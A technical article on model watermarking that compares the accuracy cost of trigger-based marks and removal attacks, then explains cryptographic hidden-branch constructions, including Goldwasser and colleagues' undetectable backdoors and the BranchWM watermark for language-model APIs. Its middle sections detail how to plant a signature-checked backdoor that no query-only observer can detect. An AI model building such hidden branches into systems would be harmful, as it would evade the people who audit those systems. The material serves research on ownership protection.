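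MEA-Defender's accuracy drop grows with the accuracy of the unmarked network. The drop was 0.82 points from 84.26%, 0.90 from 89.79%, 7.62 from 93.55% and 17.7 from 94.6%. Lv and colleagues list no unmarked accuracy in their main tables, so the drop behind their marked accuracy of 83.57% could be small or large. The most likely explanation for the pattern is that the scheme's training procedure limits how accurate a network can become, which makes little difference when the unmarked network has not trained well either. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the complexity of the loss function.

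Implementation matters too. The last three teams in the table all used ResNet-18, but their MEA-Defender networks differ by 12 points. Designers have more reason to tune their own scheme than a rival's. For an owner whose model is already well trained, however, the relevant comparisons are with the stronger unmarked networks, where both schemes lost more than a point.

### How much a label can carry

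Hu and colleagues argue that the conflict is unavoidable if the owner can see only the predicted label, Ŷ. Suppose an input has a true class, Y_sem, and the owner has also given it a secret label, Y_w, chosen independently of that class. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how many bits knowing A reveals about B. By the chain rule, what the prediction reveals about both labels splits into two parts:

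I(Ŷ; Y_sem, Y_w) = I(Ŷ; Y_sem) + I(Ŷ; Y_w | Y_sem).

A prediction with C possible values can carry at most log C bits about anything, so the left side is at most log C. Rearranging gives the bound:

I(Ŷ; Y_w | Y_sem) ≤ log C − I(Ŷ; Y_sem).

With ten equally common classes, a label carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A perfect classifier uses all of them to identify the true class, leaving none for the watermark. If the classifier is right 94.6% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine classes, identifying the true class uses 2.85 bits, which leaves at most 0.47 for the watermark.

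The bound is correct, but it applies only to inputs that must carry both labels at once. An owner with 250 triggers can give them the secret labels and all other images their true ones, as long as the network can tell the triggers from the other images. Wrong answers on the triggers don't lower accuracy on a test set that doesn't contain them, so the bound by itself implies no loss on ordinary inputs.

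An owner doesn't need much information from each trigger, because evidence adds up across triggers. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand takes about ten bits in total, and 250 triggers at 0.47 bits each could in principle supply over 100. The bound also contains no term for fine-tuning or distillation, so it can't be used to show that a mark with little effect on accuracy must be fragile.

### The test with 250 rotated images

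Hu and colleagues watermarked CIFAR-10 networks using 250 rotated training images from one class as triggers. In one version they gave every trigger the same wrong label, and in the other they gave each trigger a random label. They averaged the results over three seeds.

| Labels on the triggers | Accuracy | Secret answers before attack | After fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
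| No watermark | 93.83% | 9.20% | – | – |
| One fixed wrong label | 82.52% | 95.47% | 10.13% | 46.53% |
| Random labels | 91.55% | 92.27% | 16.13% | 13.07% |

The fixed wrong label lowered accuracy by 11.31 points, and the random labels lowered it by 2.28. Neither result tests the bound, because all 250 triggers share one true class. Y_sem therefore never varies among them, and I(Ŷ; Y_sem) is zero. The bound then allows the mark to use all 3.32 bits, so something else must have lowered the accuracy.

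One possible explanation is that the network started to mislabel most of one class. Rotated and upright pictures of a horse have much in common, so a network that learns to label rotated horses "ship" may start to mislabel upright ones. Zhu and colleagues' deliberately crude watermark worked this way on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 each class is a tenth of the test, so a network with 93.83% accuracy would lose about 9.4 points if it mislabeled a whole class. The remaining 1.9 points are close to the loss from random labels.

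The weights in the joint loss make this plausible. The triggers had a weight of 0.1, and the 5,000 upright images of their class also make up a tenth of the ordinary loss, so the two sets would have about equal influence on any feature they share. But Hu and colleagues don't report accuracy for individual classes, so this remains an inference. If it is right, the 11-point drop in accuracy comes from one particular choice of triggers, and a designer can avoid it by spreading the triggers over several classes or making them easier to distinguish from ordinary images.

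The fixed-label watermark, which reduced accuracy more, also did badly under attack. After fine-tuning, the network carrying it gave the secret answer about as often as an unmarked one.

### Hiding the mark in the runner-up probabilities

Many services return probabilities for the k most likely classes as well as the top label. TOPMark stores the mark in these probabilities so that it does not conflict with the top label. The triggers are modified ordinary inputs, such as a rotated photograph or a text with some words replaced by synonyms, and each has a secret bit.

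To read a bit, the owner sets aside the most probable classes, which hold the ordinary answer. A hash of the owner's identity, the model's identity and a secret key divides the remaining classes into two groups. The group with the higher average probability gives the bit. Suppose a rotated image of a cat gets 90% for "cat", 4% for "dog" and 2% for "deer", and the other seven classes share 4%. If the three classes in group 0 average 1% and the four in group 1 average 0.25%, the bit is 0.

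Training adds a penalty for wrong bits to the ordinary loss. The network can reduce this penalty by shifting small amounts of probability among unlikely classes without changing its top answer. The reading rule has no adjustable parts, so a dishonest claimant cannot fit it to somebody else's model afterwards. Averaging also lets the rule work with different values of k and reduces the effect of random noise in the probabilities.

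Accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points on six datasets of images, text and purchase records. On CIFAR-100 and a collection of news texts, three probabilities made the mark almost as robust as the full list did. The mark also survived Neural Dehydration, an attack that reconstructs likely triggers from the weights and trains the network to unlearn them. The mark's average score stayed above the detection threshold at every attack strength, though at the strongest setting on CIFAR-10 the spread between runs reached the threshold.

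The watermark survived least when a thief trained a CIFAR-100 copy on predicted labels alone. The copy kept only 55% of the marks, but its accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 75.6% for the original.

The main limitation is that the thief controls the stolen service and can return only the top label, in which case TOPMark cannot read the watermark. Its accuracy figures also count only the top label, so they would not reflect a change in the other probabilities, which matter to users who treat them as a measure of confidence.

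### Label-only schemes with small losses

A mark that can be read from labels alone avoids that limitation, but Xiao and colleagues found that such marks can be much easier to remove than earlier tests suggested. Their attack, WRK, strongly alters ordinary images to raise the network's error and gives them random labels. It then fine-tunes the network on these and on correctly labelled images, which disturbs the regions where triggers are likely to lie. The attack also resets the output layer and pushes it away from its old weights.

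With 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, WRK cut EWE's rate of secret answers from 99.88% to 8.75%, below the 17.53% of an unmarked network. It cut MEA-Defender's rate from 96.50% to 7.64%. Removing the mark lowered the thief's accuracy by about half a point in each case, less than embedding it had lowered the owner's, although entanglement is supposed to make removal greatly reduce accuracy.

**Class-feature Watermark.** WRK exploits the boundary between an ordinary image and its stamped version, so Xiao and colleagues use triggers that have no ordinary version. They take images from many classes outside the task (250 in the CIFAR-10 experiment) and give them all one label, as if they were a natural class. This resembles a 2018 backdoor, but fine-tuning then adds two terms to the loss. One raises the cosine similarity at each layer between the average features of the triggers and those of the task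 images. The other keeps the triggers close together in the directions where extraction is likely to distort them.

With Xiao and colleagues' watermark, accuracy fell from 93.55% to 93.26% on CIFAR-10 and by at most 0.35 points on three other datasets, but by 2.7 points on Imagenette, whose images are larger. When they replaced their similarity term with EWE's, CIFAR-10 accuracy dropped to 90.13%, although the features were slightly less entangled. So the loss of accuracy depends on how a scheme entangles the features as well as how much it entangles them.

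To verify the mark, the owner counts the triggers that receive either of the two labels they cluster around, because removal tends to move some of them to a second label. By this measure, extracted CIFAR-10 copies kept 88% to 94% of the mark, and 75% to 79% after WRK was also applied. The lowest rate was 64.67%, on CIFAR-20, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes. Hu and colleagues' tests were less favourable, with losses of 0.9 to 4.4 points and no marks left after fine-pruning on Caltech-101.

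**DeepTracer**, by Yang and colleagues, extends the composite idea to four classes. It sorts the classes into four groups by their average features and picks one class from each group. Each trigger joins four pictures, one from each chosen class, each shrunk to a quarter of the image. Its label is the class to which an unmarked network gives the lowest probability. An extra loss pulls each output towards the centre of its own class and away from the others. The owner keeps only triggers that work on the marked network and on a trial copy but not on an unmarked network.

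Accuracy rose by 0.28 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.06 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.95 on CIFAR-100. These results may make the scheme look better than it is, because the unmarked CIFAR-100 network scored only 51.67%, compared with Hu and colleagues' 75.6%. In the same table, EWE appears to raise CIFAR-100 accuracy by 7.42 points, which suggests the comparison partly reflects differences in training.

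The additional loss made the mark more durable without reducing accuracy. It increased the share of triggers to which a stolen copy gave the secret answer from 82.30% to 94.61%, and the marked network's accuracy from 84.94% to 85.59%. Filtering the triggers raised the share to 98.75%. The share was 74.70% when the thief saw only labels, and it exceeded the 20% threshold in every extraction test on CIFAR-100. The mark survived when a stolen copy's weights were rounded to four bits. At three bits, the CIFAR-10 copy was barely more accurate than guessing.

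In ***ComMark***, the trigger is a whole training image after JPEG-like compression. The owner splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each to frequencies and rounds away fine detail that people hardly notice. Compressed images make up a tenth of the training data, and all have the same target label. Half of the data in each epoch goes through simulated distortions, such as cropping, blurring and other kinds of compression, to make the mark robust and prevent accidental triggering. An additional loss term groups images with the same label.

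Triggers made from the task's own images reduced accuracy by 1.67 points on CIFAR-10, 1.53 on road signs, 1.03 on CIFAR-100 and 0.58 on faces, averaged over five runs. In the same comparison, abstract pictures reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.26 points, only slightly less. The task-image triggers still had a 98.10% success rate after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and more than 95% after 90% pruning.

Some of the extraction results are weaker evidence than they seem. One stolen road-sign classifier gave the secret answer to every trigger but classified only 3.74% of ordinary signs correctly. A useless copy that always gave that answer would score about the same. The CIFAR-10 copies are better evidence, since one was 72.32% accurate and still gave the secret answer to 98.93% of the triggers.

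## How a cryptographic reduction can show that accuracy is unchanged

The embedding methods measured so far all train the watermark into the weights the host model uses for ordinary inputs, so only a test can show how much accuracy they lose. An owner can instead leave those weights unchanged and put the watermark in a separate branch that answers only when it recognises a trigger. The host model answers every other input as before, so accuracy can't fall by more than the share of ordinary inputs that set off the branch by mistake.

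That share depends on how the branch recognises triggers. If it uses a trained network, the owner has to measure how often false alarms happen, but if it checks a cryptographic code, the owner can prove that they practically never happen. The proof is a reduction, which shows that frequent false alarms would let someone break a cryptographic tool that experts believe to be secure.

### A separately trained trigger network

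Wang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Free Fine-tuning*, put a second network, PTYNet, beside the host. PTYNet is a ResNet-18 that never sees the host's training data. Its triggers are photographs whose background the owner has replaced. It learns to give each kind of trigger a secret class, and to assign every other picture to an extra output that means "normal". For each class that has a trigger, the owner adds the two networks' probabilities:

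combined score = host's probability + α · PTYNet's probability.

The other classes keep the host's probability, and the model outputs the class with the highest score. Suppose the host gives an ordinary picture an 80% probability of being "cat". PTYNet puts almost all its probability on "normal", which isn't added to any class's score, so the answer stays "cat". If the picture is a trigger for "lorry", PTYNet adds nearly 100% to the score for "lorry", so the answer becomes "lorry".

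This works only if α is about 1. At α = 0.75, PTYNet can't change the host model's prediction when the host's top class leads the secret class by more than 75 percentage points. On Inception, one of the ImageNet networks, only 34.7% of triggers produced the secret class at α = 0.75, compared with 99.8% at α = 1. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 66.9% or 67.0% at every setting from 0.5 to 1.5.

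The table's three kinds of background are one fixed picture, a picture chosen to suit the subject (a street behind a car, say), and a new picture that a generative model makes each time.

| Dataset and hosts | Trigger background | Host alone | Host with PTYNet | Triggers given the secret answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, three networks | Fixed | 74.3% | 73.1% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet, six networks | Fixed | 64.3% | 64.2% | 99.5% |
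| ImageNet, six networks | Picked to suit the subject | 64.3% | 64.2% | 100% |
| ImageNet, six networks | Generated | 64.3% | 58.1% | 65.2% |

The host's weights were the same with and without PTYNet, so all the lost accuracy comes from PTYNet's false alarms. With fixed or picked backgrounds, no ImageNet network's accuracy changed by more than 0.1 points, and four vision transformers did equally well. With generated backgrounds the average loss was 6.2 points, although Wang and colleagues describe all three strategies as causing no loss. A generator can produce many different backgrounds, and a network that has to recognise all of them will probably recognise some in ordinary photographs too.

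For comparison, they fine-tuned the same six kinds of ImageNet network on pictures stamped with text, and accuracy fell from 68.0% to 40.4%. Lukas and colleagues found that this kind of trigger lowered accuracy on ImageNet by only about one point, so the larger drop is probably a worst case for fine-tuning.

A measured false-alarm rate holds only for the kind of picture in the test. If PTYNet had changed no answers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, the owner could be 95% confident that it changes fewer than 0.006% (3 divided by 50,000) of answers on similar photographs. That limit would not cover pictures from another source, whose backgrounds might look more like the trigger's. PTYNet recognises triggers by resemblance, so 74.5% of them still worked on Inception after heavy blurring. The same tolerance lets an ordinary picture set it off, and nobody can work out from its millions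 of weights how many such pictures exist.

### A checksum with a known false-alarm rate

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied an attack much like the one in *BadNets*, but replaced the trained detector with a calculation. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company hides a branch in the classifier, then sells customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

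Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple checksum. Suppose the model's input is a list of numbers. The trainer divides the list into n groups and picks n secret bits, v₁ to vₙ, at random. A group's parity is 1 if it contains an odd number of non-negative entries, and 0 if it contains an even number. Then

h(x) = 1 if the parity of group i equals vᵢ for every i from 1 to n, and h(x) = 0 otherwise.

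The combined model outputs the host's answer when h(x) is 0 and the branch's answer when h(x) is 1. To turn any input into a trigger, the trainer flips the sign of one number in each group with the wrong parity. One further number determines the branch's answer, so a trigger differs from the original input in at most n + 1 places.

For any fixed input, the parities are also fixed, and each secret bit matches its group's parity with probability 1/2, so the whole checksum passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. That is about one in a million with 20 groups, and about 10⁻⁶¹⁶ with 2,048, the example Goldwasser and colleagues give.

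The probability 2⁻ⁿ is an average over the trainer's random choice of bits, and a particular choice can give a higher or lower probability. For example, if every number is a pixel brightness from 0 to 255, no entry is negative, so all ordinary pictures have the same parities and either all or none of them reach the branch. The trainer picks bits that send them all to the branch with a probability of only 2⁻ⁿ, so the average is still 2⁻ⁿ.

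For any source of inputs, at most a fraction 2^(−n/2) of the possible choices let more than a 2^(−n/2) share of the inputs pass, since otherwise the average share would be higher than 2⁻ⁿ. With 128 groups, both bounds are about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. The checksum therefore already preserves accuracy, without cryptography or a test set.

Its weakness is that anyone who knows the groups can compute the parities of a single trigger, read off the secret v, and make as many triggers as they like. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replaced the checksum with a digital signature, which is hard to forge even for someone who has seen many examples.

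### What the cryptographic terms mean

Cryptographers state security in terms of a security parameter n, which roughly corresponds to the length of the key. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in probabilistic polynomial time, meaning that it may make random choices and its number of steps is at most some polynomial in n, such as n³.

A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not, although 1/n¹⁰⁰ is smaller until n reaches about 1,000. An efficient algorithm can repeat an attempt only polynomially many times, which isn't enough to turn a negligible chance of success into a noticeable one.

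Indistinguishability describes what an efficient algorithm can learn from samples. Let Pₙ and Qₙ be two families of probability distributions, and let A be an algorithm that receives a sample Z and outputs 0 or 1. The families are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient A,

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Pₙ] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Qₙ]| is negligible.

An algorithm A compares two models by sending inputs of its choice to one of them and reading the answers. A's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for one model and for the other, so an algorithm that always outputs 1 has no advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that works this way has more than a negligible advantage.

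A message authentication code (MAC) lets two parties who share a secret key check that nobody else wrote or altered a message. Its three algorithms generate the key, compute a short tag from the key and a message, and check whether a tag fits a message. HMAC, a widely used MAC, computes its tag by hashing the key and the message together, then hashing the key again with the result. According to the draft US standard *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024), someone who tries 2ᵗ different tags, each λ bits long, finds a valid one with probability 2^(t−λ). With 64-bit tags and a limit of 2²⁴ (about 17 million) failed attempts, the chance of a forgery is 2⁻⁴⁰, roughly one in a trillion.

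A digital signature does a similar job with two keys:

- Gen(1ⁿ) produces a private signing key, sk, and a public verification key, vk.
- Sign(sk, m) produces a signature σ on the message m.
- Verify(vk, m, σ) accepts or rejects the signature.

Anyone can therefore check a signature, but only the holder of sk can make one. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, a current US standard, is 2,420 bytes (Connolly, 2026, *Security Considerations for ML-DSA*).

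A game defines what it means for a signature to be unforgeable. The forger receives vk and may ask for signatures on any messages it chooses. It wins if it then produces a valid pair of message and signature that it did not receive. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger F satisfies

Pr[F outputs a new pair (m*, σ*) with Verify(vk, m*, σ*) = accept] ≤ negl(n),

where negl(n) is some negligible function. A new signature on an old message counts as a win. Ordinary unforgeability is slightly weaker, because only a signature on a new message counts. The game for a MAC is the same except that the forger has no public key and asks for tags.

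### Putting a signature check beside the model

In the signature version, the branch reads each input as three parts, x = (w, y, σ). The last part, σ, is where a signature would be, y is one bit, and w is everything else. The altered model h̃ is built from the host h as follows:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) = accept, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To make a trigger, the holder of sk chooses y to get the answer they want, signs (w, y), and writes the signature into the place for σ. Images and other numerical inputs need a way to hold bits, for example in the signs of the numbers, and enough room for them. At one bit per number, a CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 bits, which is enough for a 256-bit HMAC tag but not for a 2,420-byte signature (19,360 bits).

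Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, then every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that is black-box undetectable. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. Adi and colleagues had to worry about people making new triggers, because an owner reveals some triggers when proving ownership.

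To prove undetectability by reduction, suppose an efficient algorithm A could tell h̃ from h with some advantage δ by sending queries. The two models give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature, so with probability at least δ, A must send an input that has one.

A forger can therefore train h itself and run A, answering A's queries with h. It checks each query with the public key and submits the first valid signature it finds as its forgery. The forger never needs sk and succeeds with probability at least δ, so δ must be negligible if the signature scheme is unforgeable.

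With a MAC, the forger has no public key to check which of A's q queries contains a valid tag. It can pick a query at random and submit its tag, which succeeds with probability at least δ/q. If the MAC is secure, δ/q is negligible, and since q is polynomial in n, δ must still be negligible. BranchWM, the design by Zhao and colleagues, uses a MAC.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a watermark by adding a signature check beside an unchanged ResNet-18. The triggers were 100 handwritten digits from MNIST. HMAC computed a secret label for each one from a key and the picture. The auditor sends a signature with each trigger. The model gave the secret label to every trigger that came with a valid signature. Without valid signatures, it did so for 14% of the triggers on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet.

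The marked model's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet, the same as the unmarked model's. No test picture came with a signature, so the construction guarantees equal accuracy, and the measurement only checks the code.

### From unforgeability to accuracy

Accuracy concerns ordinary inputs, which nobody chooses in order to reach the branch. This makes the argument simpler, because the reduction can use the source of those inputs as the forger.

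1. Let D be the distribution of ordinary inputs, and let β be the probability that an input drawn from D carries a valid signature. Drawing an input from D is an efficient procedure that does not use sk. For an image classifier, it amounts to taking a photograph.
2. Consider a forger that ignores vk, asks for no signatures, draws one input from D, and submits whatever stands in the places for the message and the signature. It wins with probability exactly β. If the signature scheme is unforgeable, β is negligible.
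3. The two models can differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so Pr[h̃(x) ≠ h(x)] ≤ β for an ordinary input x.
4. The accuracies of two models differ by no more than the share of inputs on which they disagree, which here is at most β.

The word "negligible" describes what happens as n grows, so a numerical example helps. Suppose forging a signature takes at least 2¹²⁸ operations, a common design target, and drawing one ordinary input takes 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. Then 2⁸⁸ draws would take 2¹²⁸ operations. If β were larger than about 2⁻⁸⁸, or 3 × 10⁻²⁷, repeated draws would be expected to produce a forgery in fewer than 2¹²⁸ operations, which contradicts the assumption. At that limit, a service that answered a billion ordinary queries a day for a thousand years would have roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving any different answer.

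Far weaker codes would also preserve accuracy. A 32-bit tag, the shortest that Sönmez Turan and Brandão allow, would match an ordinary input by chance about once in 4.3 billion inputs. The same service would then give a wrong answer about every four days, too rarely for any accuracy test to detect.

This result is stronger than equal accuracy, because the watermarked model gives the same output as the host on almost every input, including those the host gets wrong. The comparison is with the host itself, so no second model has to be trained as a baseline.

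Undetectability also rules out a noticeable loss for watermarks without a branch, because an observer could find the loss by counting right answers. If a watermark lowered accuracy from 94% to 93.9%, the drop would be about four standard errors on a million labelled inputs. Detecting a difference g takes on the order of 1/g² inputs. If g is noticeable, that number is polynomial, so the observer can tell the models apart efficiently.

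*SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content* (2024) extends this to every efficiently computable measure of quality, including those that score many outputs together, since a measure whose scores changed with the watermark could be used to detect it. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) therefore uses undetectability as its standard for preserving the quality of watermarked text.

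The guarantee covers only measures that can be computed efficiently. A measure of the model's worst behaviour over all possible inputs would change completely. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even if the original model had no adversarial inputs, the backdoored model would have one close to every input. No efficient observer without the key could find these inputs, and they are too rare among ordinary inputs to measurably affect average accuracy.

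### The premises

The reduction assumes that the signature scheme is secure, which nobody has proved for any scheme. Secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and a proof that they exist would also settle the P versus NP problem. The US standards institute NIST describes the signature scheme ML-DSA as "believed to be secure", even against large quantum computers.

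If the signatures turned out to be forgeable, the proof would fail, but accuracy would probably not change. An attacker could construct triggers deliberately, but photographs of cats still wouldn't carry valid signatures. Similarly, anyone who has seen a trigger for the checksum scheme may be able to forge more, yet ordinary inputs almost never pass the checksum.

**Ordinary inputs do not depend on the key.** The forger in step 2 has to draw inputs without sk, so the argument fails if the source of inputs has access to signatures. This could happen by accident if an owner reveals 100 triggers in a dispute and someone adds them to a test set of 10,000 pictures. The branch would then determine the output for all 100, which could lower the measured accuracy by up to one percentage point.

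Reusing a key could do more damage. If a company signs its outgoing messages with the same key that it uses for the watermark in a text classifier, and the two formats match, genuine messages will trigger the branch. The draft HMAC standard forbids using a message-authentication key for anything else. ML-DSA also lets the signer include a short label naming the application, and verification fails if the label differs. Connolly recommends this safeguard to prevent confusion between applications.

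**The observer only sends queries.** The undetectability theorem is about an observer who sees only the model's answers. It doesn't cover someone who reads the code or the weights, or who times the replies, which the extra check may delay. The accuracy result doesn't need this premise, because accuracy depends only on the answers, and reading the public verification key doesn't help anyone sign.

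## BranchWM, a watermark with a proof of lossless performance

Goldwasser and colleagues designed their hidden branch as an attack. BranchWM uses the same construction as an ownership mark, with a MAC in place of the signature. Zhao and colleagues published it in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2026, after a December 2023 preprint.

### A service that someone resells or impersonates

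The setting is a company that sells access to its model through an API, an interface that lets other companies' programs send queries and receive replies. An application provider pays for access, builds a product such as a chatbot on top, and sells that product to end users. Zhao and colleagues consider two ways in which the provider can cheat:

- The provider claims to use the well-known model A but runs a cheaper model B. Its users get worse answers, and A's reputation suffers.
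- The provider uses A but presents it as a model of its own, B, and wins customers with somebody else's work.

In both cases, the owner of A can query the provider's product like any other customer. If the owner sends a trigger and gets ownership evidence back, the product uses A. In the first kind of fraud, no evidence should come back. That result is less conclusive, because a provider that does use A might have altered the trigger before it reached the API.

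The owner never hands over the model, so the watermark can be placed in the software around it. This setting does not cover theft of the weights or copying by model extraction.

### Five algorithms

BranchWM consists of five algorithms:

- **KeyGen** produces the secret key k.
- **TriggerGen** takes any query x and the key, and returns a trigger version of x.
- **Deploy** takes the model's API, the owner's copyright information c and the key, and returns an API with the branch built in.
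- **Branch** sends a trigger to a suspect API and collects the reply. The trigger and the reply together are the evidence.
- **Verify** takes the evidence, c and the key, and accepts if the reply carries c.

The branch inside the owner's API has two parts. Detect checks whether a query is a trigger, and if it is, Prove puts the copyright information into the reply. Zhao and colleagues call the API's normal condition the service state and its condition after a successful check the forensic state. An API without the branch is always in the service state.

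Detect and Prove run on the owner's servers. TriggerGen and Verify stay with the owner or with a third party that both sides trust.

### One query through the system

Suppose the owner starts from the prompt "Anna was filling her bird feeders." TriggerGen computes a 512-bit tag from the prompt and the key with HMAC-SHA512. To turn the tag into text, it treats the tag as one large number and writes it in base v, where v is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, so that each digit corresponds to a token. With a vocabulary of only ten tokens, the tag 275 would become the tokens 5, 7 and 2, lowest digit first. Zhao and colleagues' examples use OPT-1.3B, an open language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token holds about 15.6 bits and the whole tag takes 33 tokens.

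TriggerGen turns these tokens into text and adds it to the end of the prompt. The text is gibberish, beginning "any committees foo labour agreeable".

When a query reaches the API, the model starts to answer it. Meanwhile, Detect cuts a fixed-length piece off the end of the query, converts its tokens back into a number (5 + 7 × 10 + 2 × 100 = 275 in the small example), and computes a tag from the rest of the query. If the number and the tag match, Prove replaces the model's reply with a statement such as "I am model B from owner A!" Otherwise, the user gets the model's reply unaltered.

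This simple version has two practical weaknesses. First, turning tokens into text and back doesn't always give the same tokens, especially if they are random, because a tokenizer may split the joined text in different places. The owner can test each trigger for this before sending it. Second, some applications add their own instructions to a customer's query before passing it on. Detect would then compute the tag from a longer prompt, and a genuine trigger would fail. If the API receives the messages separately, checking each customer message on its own would avoid this problem.

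Neither problem affects accuracy on ordinary queries. Both make the branch fail to activate when it should, and an inactive branch does not change the model's answer.

### The image version

Pictures have more room for a tag than text does. Each colour value of a pixel is a number from 0 to 255, stored in eight bits, and changing the last bit changes the value by one, which nobody can see. The last bits of a CIFAR-10 picture can hold six 512-bit tags.

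In the version that Zhao and colleagues sketch for image classifiers, TriggerGen computes the tag from a fixed part of the picture that the tag will not overwrite, such as the upper seven bits of each value, and writes the tag into the last bits. Detect recomputes the tag and compares it with the last bits of the picture it receives. If they match, the API returns the last bit of the tag, 0 or 1, as the predicted class.

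One trigger's bit is weak evidence, but many together are strong. Each bit is effectively random to anyone without the key, so an unrelated classifier matches it at most half the time, however it processes the pictures. The chance that such a classifier matches 20 triggers in a row is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

Ngo and colleagues presented their signature-check watermark with an attack that hides its codes in the last bits in the same way, and they measured how the hiding affects accuracy. An unmarked ResNet-18 scored 92.26% on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures and 92.29% on pictures with a message and a 512-bit signature written into them, so the hidden code doesn't disturb ordinary classification. When the signature was even one pixel out of place, the branch did not respond, and the model with the branch also scored 92.29%. This kind of image trigger would probably not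 survive if a provider resized the pictures or saved them again as JPEGs.

### The definition and the proof

Zhao and colleagues call a watermark *performance-lossless* if deploying it has only a negligible effect on the protected model's performance. The formal version compares two services, the original API_M and the same API with the branch, API_WM. An observer A sends queries to one of them and outputs 0 or 1. For every efficient A,

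|Pr[A outputs 1 with API_WM] − Pr[A outputs 1 with API_M]| ≤ ε(λ),

where λ is the security parameter and ε is a negligible function.

The proof has three premises:

- The MAC is unforgeable.
- When Detect rejects a query, the API returns exactly what the model alone would have returned.
- The observer sees only replies. It has neither the key nor a view of the weights and software.

The argument then takes three steps:

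1. Suppose an observer gets the branch to respond with probability p. One of its queries must then contain a prompt followed by a valid tag on that prompt, so a forger could use the observer to break the MAC, by the same reduction as for Goldwasser and colleagues' branch. Since the MAC is unforgeable, p is negligible.
2. As long as the branch does not respond, the two services draw their replies from the same distribution. This is the right comparison for a language model, which picks its words partly at random and may answer one question in two ways.
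3. The observer can tell the services apart only if the branch responds, so its advantage is at most p.

Zhao and colleagues argue for the first step, which they call soundness, and treat the rest as evident from the construction. They also show completeness, meaning that the owner's triggers always work. The same key and prompt always give the same tag, so Detect always recognises an undamaged trigger.

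Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) write out the last two steps in *LoRo-Mark*, for a watermark on AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and calls tools to carry it out. They define "Bad" as the event that an unauthorised query activates the branch, show that the two services behave identically unless Bad occurs, and conclude that the observer's advantage is at most the probability of Bad. LoRo-Mark and BranchWM come from the same university, and Weiming Zhang worked on both.

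### An observer who already has triggers

The preprint's definition lets the observer use both the API and TriggerGen, which supplies triggers. Access to TriggerGen means that no working watermark can meet the definition as it stands. The observer can always tell whether the service has the branch by requesting one trigger, submitting it, and checking whether the reply is a statement of ownership. The better the watermark works for its owner, the more reliable this test is.

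It makes sense to include such an observer in the definition because a suspect provider can act as one. The owner sends triggers through the provider's product, so the provider sees each of them. It may record them and try to learn how to make more.

The fix is to disallow queries built from triggers the observer already has. The definition of an unforgeable MAC has the same exception, since a forger doesn't win by returning a tag it asked for. Zhao and colleagues also use the exception in a separate property, which they call the unlearnable trigger in their first draft. In that property, an observer may collect triggers for any prompts it chooses, and must then produce a working trigger for a different prompt.

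The exception has to cover every query whose prompt the observer has already received a tag for. Excluding only the exact texts the observer received would be enough for the gibberish triggers, where each tag has essentially one spelling. But with the natural-looking triggers described below, many different texts encode the same tag. An observer could replace the last word of such a trigger, and in about half of all cases the new text would still carry the right tag without being one of the texts received.

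With that exception, the proof holds. The forger answers the observer's requests for triggers by requesting tags itself. If the observer activates the branch with a new prompt, the forger has a valid tag on a new message.

Zou and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving their observer no triggers. Their definition is therefore consistent but weaker, because it doesn't cover a provider who has been tested once and kept the queries. The repaired definition covers this provider, who can activate the branch with old triggers but can't make a trigger for a new prompt.

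The gap hardly matters for accuracy. Ordinary users have no access to TriggerGen, and their queries are not copies of the owner's triggers, so the version without a trigger source already covers them. The gap does affect the claim that BranchWM is undetectable to someone the owner has investigated.

### How often an ordinary query would activate the branch

A good MAC gives tags that look random to anyone without the key. For a tag of n bits, the last part of an ordinary query then matches the correct tag with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Over q queries, the chance of any accidental match is at most q/2ⁿ. With a 128-bit tag and 10¹² queries, that is

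10¹² / (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

A service that answers a billion queries a day would take almost three years to reach 10¹² queries, and an accidental match would spoil only one reply.

The table shows how the tag's length affects the risk and the trigger's length. The second column assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the third applies to the natural-looking triggers, which carry one bit per token.

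| Tag length | Tokens in a gibberish trigger | Tokens in a natural-looking trigger | Expected accidental matches in 10¹² queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 3 | 32 | 233 |
| 64 bits | 5 | 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 128 bits | 9 | 128 | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 512 bits | 33 | 512 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴³ |

The 512-bit tags in Zhao and colleagues' examples are far longer than needed to preserve accuracy. An owner could cut them to 128 bits and make every trigger about a quarter as long.

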